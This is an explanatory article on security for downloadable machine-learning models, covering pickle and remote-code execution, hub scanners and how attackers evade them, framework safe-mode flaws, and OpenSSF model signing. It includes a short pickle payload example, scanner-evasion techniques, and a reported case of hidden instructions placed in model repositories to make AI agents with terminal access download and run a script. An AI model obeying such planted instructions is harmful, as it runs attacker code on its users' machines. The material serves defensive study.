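# Combining signature checks and sandboxing to enforce trust boundaries for machine-learning models

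## How a model file comes to run code, and the three controls meant to stop it

A machine-learning model usually reaches its users as a set of files, together called the model artifact. The largest files hold the weights, the numbers that training produced. Smaller ones hold the configuration (how many layers the network has and how wide they are), the tokenizer that cuts text into units for the model, and sometimes Python code. Developers publish model artifacts on model hubs, websites that store and distribute them. Hugging Face, one of the most widely used hubs, held around 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). A developer typically loads a model with a single line of code that downloads the files and builds a working model in memory.

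Loading a model can run a program that the uploader wrote, even though it looks like opening a document. That program runs with the privileges of whoever loaded the model, so it can read that person's files, collect saved passwords and open network connections. According to *Spark ML Model Security*, the security guidance for the widely used data-processing system Apache Spark, loading a model is equivalent to loading and executing code, and the same holds for scikit-learn, PyTorch and TensorFlow.

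A trust boundary is the point where files or code from one party start to act with another party's privileges. To guard the boundary between a model's publisher and its user, a hub can scan model files when they are uploaded, the publisher can sign them cryptographically, and the user can confine the process that loads them. Code can get in by two main routes, and what each of these three controls can do depends on the route.

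### Pickle: a file made of instructions

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk, and PyTorch, a leading neural-network framework, has traditionally used it for weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions that a small interpreter follows to rebuild the saved object. Some instructions supply values, one imports a function by name, and another calls that function.

The calling instruction has an honest purpose, because some objects need more than a copy of their fields. A class can therefore define a method, `__reduce__`, that returns a function and the arguments for it. Pickle writes both into the file, and on loading the interpreter calls the function with those arguments. The format places no limit on which function this may be. Python's *pickle*, the reference page for the module, includes a harmless demonstration, written by hand:

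```
cos
system
(S'echo hello world'
tR.
```

The `c` imports the function `system` from the module `os`. The bracket marks where the arguments begin, `S` adds a piece of text, `t` gathers everything since the bracket into a tuple, and `R` calls the function with that tuple. The full stop ends the file. Since `os.system` runs its text as an operating system command, loading this file prints "hello world" on the screen. To run a different command, an attacker would only have to change the text between the quotation marks. Pickle stores functions by name, so the file doesn't need to contain the code for `system`, which comes with every Python installation.

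A loader can restrict which functions and classes a model file may use. When an instruction requests one, the interpreter calls the method `find_class`, which a programmer can override to permit only those on a short list, called a load policy. PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, used unrestricted pickle by default until version 2.6, which made a restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, the default. PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change*, the notice that announced the switch, cited a case in which a ByteDance intern had planted exploits in model checkpoints (saved weights) to attack training on a large cluster. The restricted mode accepts arrays of numbers and simple types and blocks imports during loading. But OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that a crafted checkpoint could corrupt memory inside the restricted loader and potentially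 run code, until version 2.10.0 fixed the fault.

Another answer is to use a file format that contains no instructions. Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, stores only arrays of numbers and a small header. This prevents pickle attacks through weight files, but other data-only formats can still be unsafe. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examined loaders that restore a complete model and are promoted as secure, and reported six previously unknown vulnerabilities, each of which let an attacker run arbitrary code. Some were in the "safe mode" of Keras, a framework whose files describe the model in JSON, a plain text format. These loaders are harder to secure because they have to rebuild more than numbers. A complete model with custom behaviour must be turned into working functions at some point, and whatever component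 does the conversion is open to attack.

### Remote code: Python files that the loader imports

The second route exists because weights alone are often not enough to run a model. A researcher who invents a new attention mechanism also has to ship the Python code that applies the weights, or every user would have to rewrite it. Hugging Face's Transformers library, the usual tool for loading models from that hub, therefore lets a repository include its own code.

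The library's documentation uses a harmless image classifier, `sgugger/custom-resnet50d`, as its example. As Hugging Face's *Customizing models* explains, the repository contains Python files that define the network, and an entry in its configuration file, `auto_map`, connects the library's generic class names to the classes in those files. A user then loads the model like this:

```
AutoModelForImageClassification.from_pretrained(
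    "sgugger/custom-resnet50d", trust_remote_code=True)
```

The library reads the configuration, follows `auto_map` to the Python files, downloads them and imports them. Importing a Python file executes it, so any statement outside a function runs before the model exists. The files here only define a standard image network, but one added line in either of them could open a connection to an outside server.

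The library is supposed to refuse to run a repository's code unless the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The flag is off by default, and Hugging Face advises users to turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. Because the owner can change the code after a user has read it, Hugging Face's *Loading models* also recommends naming a specific commit, which is one fixed version in the repository's history.

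PyTorch Hub, which loads models from GitHub repositories through a file named `hubconf.py`, has a comparable flag, `trust_repo`. According to PyTorch's *torch.hub* (2025), the default setting checks a local list of trusted repositories and prompts the user only if the repository isn't on it. Because the list records repositories, an approval also covers code the owner writes later.

Both flags can only allow or block the code, and allowed code gets all of the user's access. Blocking has also failed. A crafted field in a model's `config.json` made Transformers download and run an attacker's code even with `trust_remote_code=False`, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, reports in *Unauthenticated remote code execution in HuggingFace transformers via config injection* that it affected only versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x on machines that also had the optional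 `kernels` package. The flaw was present in releases for about six months, until March 2026. An affected user who had set the flag as advised would have had no protection from the attack and no warning of it.

### What each party assumes the others have checked

Siddiq and colleagues describe three parties: the model creator, the hub (which they call the platform maintainers) and the consumer who loads the model. Consumers assume that the hub's interfaces and default settings are safe, and they read a high download count as a sign that somebody has checked the model. Hubs assume that creators follow safe publishing practices, while creators rely on the hub to isolate and verify uploads. Each assumption is reasonable alone, but together they mean a model can pass from creator to consumer without anyone having examined it.

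Consumers are in the weakest position because many do not know what they have agreed to. In more than 600 developer discussions, Siddiq and colleagues found many users who believed that the trust flag allowed only metadata to load. Others thought that naming a version switched trust on, or the reverse. Yet Digregorio and colleagues found that most frameworks and hubs deal with the risk partially at best, often by passing it to the user. Apache Spark's guidance explicitly makes the end user or the organisation that deploys the model ultimately responsible for security.

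### Three scenarios

Siddiq and colleagues describe three ways an attacker can exploit this arrangement. In each, the consumer ends up running hostile code, but the code enters at a different place.

In **S1, the malicious fork**, an attacker copies a harmless model, adds a payload to its custom code, and uploads the result to their own repository as an improved or compatible version. The attack works only if the victim picks that repository and allows its code to run.

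A case from May 2026 is close to S1. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, that imitated a genuine OpenAI release and copied its description almost word for word. It reached the top of the hub's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that researchers at HiddenLayer, the security company that exposed the repository, judged the figures "almost certainly artificially inflated", so the download count is not a reliable measure of the number of victims. Unlike in S1, the instructions told users to start a script by hand, so the malware did not depend on a model loader.

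Two details of its design matter for the controls. The script fetched its next command from a public website for storing text, so the attackers could replace the payload without changing the repository. The final program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, checked whether it was running in a virtual machine or under a debugger, where analysts usually observe suspicious software.

**S2, the hijacked trusted account.** The attacker steals a respected maintainer's credentials and uploads the altered model to the genuine repository. Users are more willing to enable remote code because the name is correct and the maintainer's reputation is real.

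**S3, tampering in transit or in a cache.** The attacker changes the files on their way to the user, for instance on a compromised mirror, or replaces the copy that the loading library keeps on disk. The creator's repository is unaffected. Caching can make the attack persist, since later loads can execute the altered copy without network traffic. By default, PyTorch's hub function uses a cached copy whenever it finds one.

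CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, and Hugging Face disagree about how much a stray file in a cache matters. In September 2026 CERT/CC published a note on Transformers versions 4.57.0 to 5.16.1. One function in these versions wrote a repository's Python file to the local cache before asking the user for consent, and the file stayed there even if the user declined. CERT/CC warned that a later, trusted load might run it. Hugging Face fixed the order of the steps in version 5.17.0 but rejected the warning and asked for a working demonstration. It argued that two repositories or two versions cannot share a path, because the path of each cached file includes the 40-character identifier of its commit. This argument looks sound for the accidental mix-up that CERT/CC described, but it does not cover deliberate tampering, because somebody could edit a cached file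 without changing its path.

### Digests, signatures and the other terms

A file's digest, the fixed-length output of a cryptographic hash function, can be used to check whether the file has changed. The same bytes always give the same digest, and with a good function nobody can find a second file that matches. In PyTorch's hub, the file name `resnet18-5c106cde.pth` contains the first eight digits of the file's SHA-256 digest, and the download function can compare them with the digest of the downloaded file. This check is off by default. Eight hexadecimal digits are also only 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possibilities, which an ordinary computer can search. They are enough to catch a broken download, but protection against a determined attacker needs the full 256 bits.

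A digest helps only if it comes from a source the attacker does not control. A digital signature addresses this. The publisher uses a private key to compute a value from the digest, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed those exact bytes. For a model with many files, the publisher can sign a manifest that lists each file and its digest. For pickle data, Python's maintainers suggest HMAC, a related technique in which the writer and reader share a secret key. HMAC suits two programs under the same owner, but it would fail on a public hub because anyone able to check a file could also forge one.

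An attestation is a signed statement about an artifact or a running machine, such as "this scanner examined the files with this digest and found nothing". A sandbox limits which files, network addresses, processes and devices a program can reach. Admission control decides whether a program may start, for example by refusing any model server whose model lacks a valid signature.

The check-to-use gap is the interval between verifying bytes and using them. Suppose a program computes the digest of a file on disk and approves it, and the loader opens the file a minute later. Anything with permission to write to that disk can swap the file in the meantime, and the loader then runs bytes that nobody checked, even though the check itself was correct.

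A scan can show that the files contain none of the patterns the scanner could detect on the day it ran, but not that they are harmless. A signature can show that someone holding a particular key approved these exact bytes, but not whether the key's owner is honest or still controls it. A sandbox can limit what the loading process reaches on the host, but it cannot distinguish hostile code from friendly code or prevent misuse of the access it allows.

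The fake privacy filter shows how these limits combine. A signature on its files would have stayed valid while the payload changed on another website. A sandbox without network access would have stopped the script at its first download, if the user had run the script inside one.

### The call to join them

Apache Spark's guidance recommends validating hashes or signatures and running models in isolated environments with restricted access to files, networks and credentials, but it lists these as separate steps for the user to carry out. Siddiq and colleagues, who found around 45,000 repositories across five hubs with code that runs when a model is loaded, call for research on automated enforcement frameworks that define trust boundaries explicitly, "combining cryptographic integrity verification with runtime isolation". They also want research on ways to link these measures to vulnerability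 detection at upload, and they ask the hubs for sandboxing by default and mandatory checks of integrity and provenance (where a file came from and who made it).

Siddiq and colleagues list the framework as future work and tested no such system. Their measurements support the claim that present defences leave gaps, but do not yet show that a combined system would close them. The case for combining the controls rests on how they depend on one another. A scan result is useful to a consumer only if it refers to the same bytes the consumer is about to load, which a digest can confirm. A verified signature does not determine what the signed code should be allowed to access.

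### Harm to the host and backdoors in the weights

A backdoor in the weights differs from the attacks described so far, which harm the host, the machine that loads the model. An attacker trains or alters the network so that it behaves normally until a chosen trigger, such as a particular phrase, appears in its input, and then gives the output the attacker wants. Siddiq and colleagues trace the idea to BadNets, an early demonstration, and note later work in which backdoors survived both further training and compression of the model. They exclude backdoors from their threat model but warn that one artifact could carry both kinds of attack.

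None of the three controls reliably detects this kind of backdoor. A scanner that searches for dangerous code finds only numbers. A signature on backdoored weights still verifies, and can at most help trace who published them. The sandbox does not block the harmful act because that act is an answer from the model, which the sandbox is designed to let through.

Some attacks fall between the two kinds. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news report, describes five malicious repositories that a security specialist, Düzgün, found among 3.27 million on Hugging Face. In the campaign he studied most closely, the attackers had appended a Windows program to a model file in GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. Programs that load GGUF files ignore the appended part, so the model worked as usual. The attackers had also edited the chat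 template, the text that determines how a conversation becomes input for the model, so that every reply began with a command to extract and start the hidden program. Loading the model or chatting with it did not infect the computer unless the user ran that command. In three other repositories, hidden instructions were meant to make AI agents with access to a terminal download and run a script. Düzgün has released a tool that looks for such instructions and for hidden programs without running the model. It can't search for a backdoor in the weights the way it searches a chat template, because such a backdoor leaves no text.

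## Scanning at upload: what model hubs check and what they miss

Scanning is the only one of the three controls that a hub can apply without any effort from publishers or users. To find out how much code there is to scan, Siddiq and colleagues started from a published list of the 15 most popular model hubs and kept those that met four conditions: the hub was open to the public, a program could list all its repositories, it worked with a standard loading function, and repositories could supply their own code. The five that qualified were Hugging Face, OpenCSG, ModelScope, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub.

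On the larger hubs, the researchers counted every repository that had a tag for custom code or contained a Python file with a name typical of such code, such as `hubconf.py` or anything beginning with `modeling_`. They counted every repository on OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library. The counts add up to 46,097, which they report as around 45,000. Such repositories make up between 1.7% and 4.7% of the total on the three large hubs, but uploaders created 4,898 of them on Hugging Face in April 2025, up from fewer than a hundred a month in late 2022. The count may be somewhat high, because a matching filename shows only that a repository can run code at loading, and some of these models might load without it.

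Many repositories also contain scripts that never run during loading, such as old training code. To exclude these, Siddiq and colleagues used JARVIS, a program that maps the function calls in a codebase. They started from the files that a loading library imports first, followed every import and call from there, and discarded whatever they could not reach. Of 128,487 Python files, 67,009 remained. Python programs can choose what to import while running, so this method can miss code, and the researchers treat their results as a lower bound.

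### What four analysis tools found in the code

Siddiq and colleagues then ran four tools on the remaining files. Bandit and Semgrep search source code for risky patterns, CodeQL traces how data moves through a program, and YARA compares files with signatures, many written to recognise malware. The table gives the share of custom-code repositories in which each tool reported at least one finding.

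| Hub | All repositories | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 7.7% | 4.6% | 5.2% | 7.0% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 31.9% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 6.7% | 15.9% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 75.0% | 12.5% | none | 75.0% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 46.2% | 38.5% | none | 11.5% |

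Most of the findings are minor. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings concern `assert` statements, a debugging aid that is rarely harmful. More than 98% of CodeQL's findings there come from one rule, which looks for comparisons of secret values whose timing could reveal the secret. Some of these may be false alarms, because language-model code is full of variables called "token", meaning a unit of text, and a rule that recognises secrets by name could mistake them for credentials.

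Semgrep's findings are more serious. On Hugging Face, about 65% of the weaknesses it classified involve deserializing untrusted data, mostly through pickle. Bandit also reported 3,803 places where model code unsafely downloads more files from the hub, a problem in the same category as downloading code without an integrity check. A signature on the repository would not cover those later downloads.

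Only YARA was meant to look for malicious code rather than careless code, and its results are weak evidence. On Hugging Face, 83% of the matches were for a file format used in 3D visualisation, and about 4% each were for traces of the virtual-machine programs VirtualBox and QEMU. In their results section, Siddiq and colleagues treat such matches as markers of file types and environments and see no clear evidence of malware in them. Yet they write in their conclusion that most of the "malicious code" they found consists of signs of environmental evasion. The results section is more reliable because, although malware does sometimes check for a virtual machine, as the fake privacy filter did, harmless software can contain the same strings. The study shows how much code can run at loading and how carelessly people write it, but it does not count malicious repositories.

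The researchers also tried ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit, which look for malware or dangerous model files. None of them reported anything in the code that runs when a model loads. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, because these tools mainly inspect saved model files and largely ignore the Python files beside them. Such a scanner can therefore pass a repository with harmless weights and a malicious `modeling_` file.

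### Which hubs scan

As of October 2025, Hugging Face was the only one of the five hubs that Siddiq and colleagues studied to document comprehensive automated scanning. They found no documented scanning at OpenCSG, ModelScope or PyTorch Hub, and no hub that comprehensively sandboxes custom code. OpenMMLab's maintainers review each contribution by hand, which is feasible with 16 repositories. Digregorio and colleagues, who studied an overlapping set of hubs, also found no documented scanning at Kaggle or Keras Hub, although Kaggle's own notebooks run in an isolated cloud environment.

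The situation at OpenCSG may have changed since then. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) name a closed-source scanner there called Gentel, but it did not scan the malicious test models they uploaded. ModelScope reported no problem with the test models it received.

### From push to badge at Hugging Face

Each upload to Hugging Face is a push to a Git repository, which starts the scanners. They run after the files are on the hub, so a user can download and load a malicious model before any scanner returns a result.

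ClamAV is a general antivirus program not designed specifically for models. PickleScan reads the instructions in a pickle file without executing them and lists the functions they import. TruffleHog searches for passwords and keys that the uploader left in by mistake. Two commercial products, Guardian from Protect AI and a scanner from JFrog, look for threats specific to model files. Pradhan and colleagues report that by 2026 Hugging Face had added VirusTotal, which checks a file with dozens of antivirus engines.

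PickleScan compares each imported function with a list of safe functions and a list of dangerous ones. If a function is on neither list, the hub shows it to users and leaves them to judge whether it is safe. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) object in *The Art of Hide and Seek* that few users can do this. Harmless models often import unfamiliar functions, so people learn to ignore what the hub shows them, and some dangerous functions have ordinary-looking names.

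Hugging Face then uses the most severe of the scanners' verdicts as the file's final label, which it shows as a badge. A single scanner can therefore trigger a warning, whether it detects a real attack or raises a false alarm. If no scanner reports a problem, the label is "Safe". Digregorio and colleagues found that files get this label even when none of the scanners supports their format.

Siddiq and colleagues list badges, warning banners and documentation as Hugging Face's protections for users. Their comparison, from October 2025, includes no rule that stops the loading library from opening a flagged file and no verdict tied to a file's digest. Later measurements suggest that the verdicts were still advisory. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,125 files that might contain pickle data, from popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The hub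 had a valid scan result for 8,859: 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Another 685 files contained pickle data but had no valid result.

Qin and colleagues obtained and inspected the 21 "unsafe" files and the 685 without a result, so the files were still available despite their scan status. One of the "unsafe" files was in a repository with about 600,000 downloads a month. The researchers found nothing malicious in either group, and all 21 "unsafe" labels were false alarms.

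A scan badge helps only people who look at the model's web page, and a script that loads a model by name doesn't open that page. To protect the script, the loading library would have to fetch the scan result, confirm that it applies to the digest of the downloaded file, and stop if the result is bad or missing.

### How many malicious uploads the scanners catch

In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) built ModelShield and tested it on real uploads. It loads each model in a separate process, gives it an invented input and records the requests it makes to the operating system. It raises an alarm only when those requests match one of 195 attack patterns, such as reading a private key and then sending data of similar size to an outside address.

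Ali and Case used it on 145,000 models that people had uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between 25 March and 5 May 2026. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. Two were samples of real-world malware, one of which opened a remote command line for the attacker. That model had been on the hub undetected for three days and had been downloaded 108 times.

They then tried four scanners that read files without running them. ModelScan detected 29% of the 41 models, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. The 41 are the models that ModelShield caught, and the comparison leaves out any it missed, so the scanners' true detection rates could be higher or lower.

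A published test set of 84 malicious and 252 harmless files avoids this problem. Ali and Case report that on this set, PickleScan missed 5 malicious files and raised 16 false alarms, while ModelAudit missed 2 and raised 91. ModelShield raised no false alarms but missed 37 malicious files. Of these, 23 ran without doing anything harmful (most only printed a message), and others needed Windows or software that was not installed. Running a model shows only what it does on that machine on that occasion, so an attacker can avoid detection by writing code that does nothing harmful while observed. Ali and Case therefore recommend using their method in addition to reading the files.

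### How scanners fare against attackers who prepare

Scanners perform much worse against files designed to evade them. Several scanners are open source, so an attacker can test a file against them before uploading it. Liu and colleagues systematically tested files against four scanners: PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan, and Protect AI's online service. They traced the scanners' failures to three general causes.

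- **Unsupported formats.** Across five machine-learning frameworks the researchers found 22 routes by which a loading function can end up reading pickle data. All four scanners missed 19 of them, although the test files contained a payload that any of the scanners would normally recognise.
- **Errors in the scanner.** Some files load normally in the framework but make the scanner stop with an error. Of nine such cases, seven got past all four scanners.
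- **Incomplete lists.** Python and its common libraries contain many functions that can do harm if an attacker chooses their arguments. Liu and colleagues built test files around 133 of them. The best scanner, Protect AI's, missed 89%, and the others missed nearly all.

Pradhan and colleagues tested scanners on 3,000 malicious models that used a newer family of attacks. PickleScan and ModelScan missed every one. Fickling caught them all but also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models, so its alerts were almost useless for telling malicious models from harmless ones. The researchers uploaded only a few examples to Hugging Face, since uploading thousands would have been irresponsible. All five malware scanners there missed the most evasive of the three attack types, and only PickleScan flagged the other two.

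These attacks work because a scanner examines only the model file, while part of the harmful code is in other software. The victim must also install or download that software, which makes these attacks harder to carry out than an ordinary pickle attack. However, instructions to install extra packages are common enough on model pages that many users would follow them.

Scanners improve after researchers publish an attack. Protect AI updated its service after Liu and colleagues reported their findings. In Ali and Case's later test of 15 payloads from that work, PickleScan caught 11, ModelAudit 14 and Fickling all 15. This sample overstates the scanners' performance because it includes several well-known functions that any list of dangerous functions should contain. On a broader set of 57 files from the same source, Pradhan and colleagues found that PickleScan caught 7 and ModelScan none.

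Some gaps will stay open longer because closing them would break legitimate software. For example, NVIDIA closed one route that Liu and colleagues had reported in its NeMo toolkit but postponed closing another for a year, saying a fix would make the application unusable.

### Why harmless models set off alarms

Lengthening the list of dangerous functions catches more attacks, but it also flags more harmless models, because a function that starts an attack in one file may rebuild part of a harmless model in another. Most of the 21 files that Hugging Face had wrongly marked "unsafe" were versions of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, that used one such function legitimately. In Qin and colleagues' wider test, PickleScan flagged 177 of the 697 harmless files it could scan, or about 25%. Their sample consisted largely of files for which Hugging Face had no valid result, so the rate for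 typical uploads may be lower.

Qin and colleagues therefore built DITTO, a scanner that checks both which functions a file uses and how it uses them. DITTO lets the framework find the pickle data as usual, which avoids the problem of unsupported formats for the frameworks it covers. It then simulates the pickle instructions without executing the dangerous ones and extracts the steps that lead to each suspicious call. A language model judges whether those steps appear to rebuild a model or carry out an attack.

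In a benchmark test, DITTO detected all 92 malicious files and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. This is a large improvement, but the researchers assembled the benchmark themselves, partly from the cases that had motivated the design. It is still unclear how well DITTO detects attacks by people who know how it works.

### When a framework's safe mode fails

If a scanner misses a malicious file, the next chance to stop it is when a framework opens it. Some frameworks offer a safe setting for this, and Digregorio and colleagues examined two of them closely.

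Keras's `safe_mode` option, which is on by default, blocks Lambda layers because they can contain arbitrary Python code. But a Keras file also includes a configuration that names the class of every layer, and the loader imports whatever class is named. Digregorio and colleagues found that the loader barely checked whether the name referred to a layer. A file could name an ordinary Python function that starts other programs, and Keras would call it while building the model. Safe mode did not block this because the file contained no Lambda layer.

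The Keras developers addressed this flaw (CVE-2025-1550) in version 3.9 by restricting imports to a short list of trusted modules, most of them Keras's own. The researchers then showed that an attacker could misuse functions inside those modules, including one that switches safe mode off. The developers responded with tighter checks.

Another flaw was that Keras silently ignored `safe_mode=True` when loading files in HDF5, an older format it still supports. Google's security team at first declined to treat this as a vulnerability, saying that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras developers disagreed and extended safe mode to HDF5 in version 3.11.3.

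The other safe setting is in Skops, a Hugging Face library for saving scikit-learn models. Skops lists the unfamiliar types in a file and asks the user to approve them before loading. In two of the flaws the researchers found, the names on the list could differ from what Skops ran, so even a careful user who approved only harmless names could run something else. Version 0.12.0 fixed both. Until version 0.13.0, a third flaw made Skops switch silently to a pickle-based loader when it prepared a model's documentation page.

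Such fixes help only the people who install them. Digregorio and colleagues found that, after the release of Keras 3.9, versions from 2023 were still downloaded more than most of the newer ones.

### Hugging Face's verdicts on the same flaws

Several weeks after the flaws became public, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their demonstration files to Hugging Face, with its permission, to see whether the hub's scanners would recognise them. They did not try to disguise the files, and they added some ordinary Keras models for comparison.

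| Uploaded file | PickleScan | ClamAV | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-1550 in Keras | Not a pickle | No issue | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Misuse of Keras's own functions | Not a pickle | No issue | Suspicious | Stuck in queue | None |
| The two Skops approval flaws | Not a pickle | No issue | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Harmless Keras model with a Lambda layer | Not a pickle | No issue | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
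| Harmless Keras model without one | Not a pickle | No issue | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Only Protect AI's scanner recognised CVE-2025-1550. Protect AI had added new threat definitions after the flaw became public, and Hugging Face cited the flaw as an example when it announced them. Because the hub adopts the most severe verdict, the file's final label was correct, but the file would have passed if JFrog's scanner had been the only one used.

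The final labels are hard to act on. A harmless model with a Lambda layer received the same "Unsafe" label as a working attack, while the two Skops attacks received "Safe" because none of the scanners could analyse the format. A program that reads only the final label cannot distinguish a file that several scanners examined and cleared from one that none of them could analyse.

### The case for scanning as a first filter

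Digregorio and colleagues conclude that users should treat scanners as only a first line of defence, much like antivirus software. Scanners are still worth keeping, mainly because nobody can read millions of repositories by hand, whereas a hub can scan a file once for everyone who downloads it. Even ModelShield, which has to run the model, takes 12.3 seconds for the median model and finishes 90% of its scans within 35.5 seconds. Many attackers also reuse familiar code, and ModelAudit's 93% result on real uploads suggests that an up-to-date file scanner can remove most current malicious uploads, though a prepared attacker would get past it.

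Scanning is poorly suited to be the sole basis for an automatic decision, because malicious models are rare. Ali and Case found that about one in every 2,560 models they scanned on Hugging Face was malicious. PickleScan wrongly flagged 16 of the 252 harmless files in the published test set. At those rates, it would raise about 160 false alarms for each malicious model, even if it caught every malicious one.

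In Qin and colleagues' sample of 9,544 pickle files, a loader that refused every file without a "safe" verdict would have rejected 3,704, or 39%. A loader that refused only files marked "unsafe" would have blocked 21 harmless files and, as far as anyone knows, no attacks.

Scan results would allow a less crude rule if they recorded the file's digest, each scanner's name and version, the scan date, and whether each scanner supported the file's format. A loader could then distinguish "examined and nothing found" from "not examined", and could request a new scan when a result predates the disclosure of a flaw such as CVE-2025-1550.

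## Signing models: OpenSSF signatures at NVIDIA and Kaggle

Digests in scan records and digests of a model's files both need signatures to protect them from tampering. The main shared format for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that develops security tools for open-source software.

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025. In June, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the format as a separate standard, so that other programmers could write compatible tools in languages besides Python.

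### From files to a signed bundle

OMS treats a model as a directory of files, whatever their format. Signing adds one file, by default called `model.sig`, and leaves the others as they were. The tool works in four steps:

1. It computes a digest of each file, usually with SHA-256. It can also divide very large files into pieces and hash each piece.
2. It writes a manifest that lists every path with its digest. From this list it calculates a root digest, a single value that other documents can use to refer to the whole model.
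3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard layout for claims about software in which a "subject" identifies the artifact and a "predicate" holds the claim. It then signs the statement and places the statement and signature together in a container called a DSSE envelope.
4. It stores the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, along with the material for checking the signature. Sigstore is an open-source signing project, but OMS uses its bundle format for every signing method.

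If publishers instead signed each file separately, users could combine signed files that were never meant to work together, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out. An attacker could do the same on purpose, for example by pairing the current weights with an older configuration, and each signature would still be valid. A signed manifest specifies which files belong together.

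### A three-file example

Suppose a publisher signs a model that consists of a configuration, a tokenizer and one file of weights. In simplified form, with invented and shortened digests, the statement looks like this:

```
subject:    demo-model            e4c2...
predicate:  config.json           3f9a...
            model.safetensors     b07c...
            tokenizer.json        91de...
```

The value in the first line is the root digest. This layout follows ralphbean's description in *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, a discussion among the project's developers. Sigstore's introduction to the tool, *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), instead describes the subject as the list of files.

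To verify the model, the tool checks the signature on the statement. It then hashes the files on disk again and compares the result with the signed manifest.

| Change after signing | What the tool finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three digests match | Success |
| Someone edits `config.json` | Its digest differs from the manifest | Mismatch |
| Someone deletes `tokenizer.json` | The manifest lists a missing file | Mismatch |
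| Someone adds `hubconf.py` | The directory holds a file that the manifest doesn't list | Mismatch, unless the user has chosen to ignore unsigned files |
| Someone edits `config.json` and corrects its digest in `model.sig` | The signature doesn't fit the altered statement | Invalid signature |

In a demonstration, Red Hat signed one of IBM's Granite language models and then deleted `config.json`. The tool reported "Signature mismatch". Since version 1.1.0, the error also includes details of the cause.

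The option to ignore unsigned files arrived in the same version, according to Sigstore's *Releases*. It is convenient when someone has added a harmless note to the directory. But some loaders look for files by name, as PyTorch Hub does with `hubconf.py`, so an added file could run despite being unsigned.

The release notes also describe a serious fault in the command-line tool of version 1.0. When verification failed, the tool could still report that the model had passed and return a success exit code. A deployment script that relied on that code would then have loaded the altered model. Version 1.0.1 fixed the fault.

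### Keys, certificates and logged identities

Anyone can create a private key and sign a model with it. To connect a signature with a particular publisher, the verifier must already know something about that publisher. The signing method determines what the verifier needs to know.

| Signing method | What the bundle contains for checking | What the verifier must know in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | The public key or its identifier | The publisher's genuine public key |
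| Certificate | The certificate chain | A root certificate that the verifier trusts |
| Short-lived Sigstore identity | A certificate and an entry in a public log | The publisher's exact identity and the login service that vouches for it |

When a publisher signs with a long-lived key, the verifier must get the public key from somewhere other than the model's directory, because an attacker who replaces the model can also replace the bundle and the key inside it. The publisher must also keep the private key secret for years, since anyone who steals it can sign any number of malicious models.

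A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a named owner, so a verifier that trusts one root can accept signatures from many publishers. In the tool's documented examples, the verifier supplies the certificate chain but no publisher's name. An organisation should therefore choose a root that issues certificates only to signers the organisation trusts.

OpenSSF recommends Sigstore's method, which it calls keyless signing because the publisher has no long-term key to protect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how it works. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated training job identifies itself in a similar way. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that links this identity to a key and lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records the signing in a public, append-only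 log, and the tool stores proof of that entry in the bundle. Users can still verify the model after the certificate expires, because the log entry has a timestamp.

IBM signs Granite models this way, though it labels the feature experimental. According to IBM's *Signature verification*, a user must give the tool a particular IBM email address and the address of IBM's login service. IBM lists both in its documentation, so an attacker who alters the model's page on a hub doesn't change the identity users should expect.

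Someone with a stolen login can still sign a model, but the signature will appear in the public log. Sigstore advises publishers to watch the log for signatures they did not make. Google's claim that logging rules out giving different users different versions of a model seems too strong, because a publisher, or a thief using its identity, could log signatures for two versions and both would verify. Somebody still has to notice the unexpected entry.

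### NVIDIA's catalog and Kaggle's uploads

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025. In *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, NVIDIA says this made the catalog the first major hub to offer signed models. The company signs each version just before publication, using a certificate, and marks the model's page with a "Signed" badge. To check a model, a user downloads the files, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then runs the OpenSSF tool.

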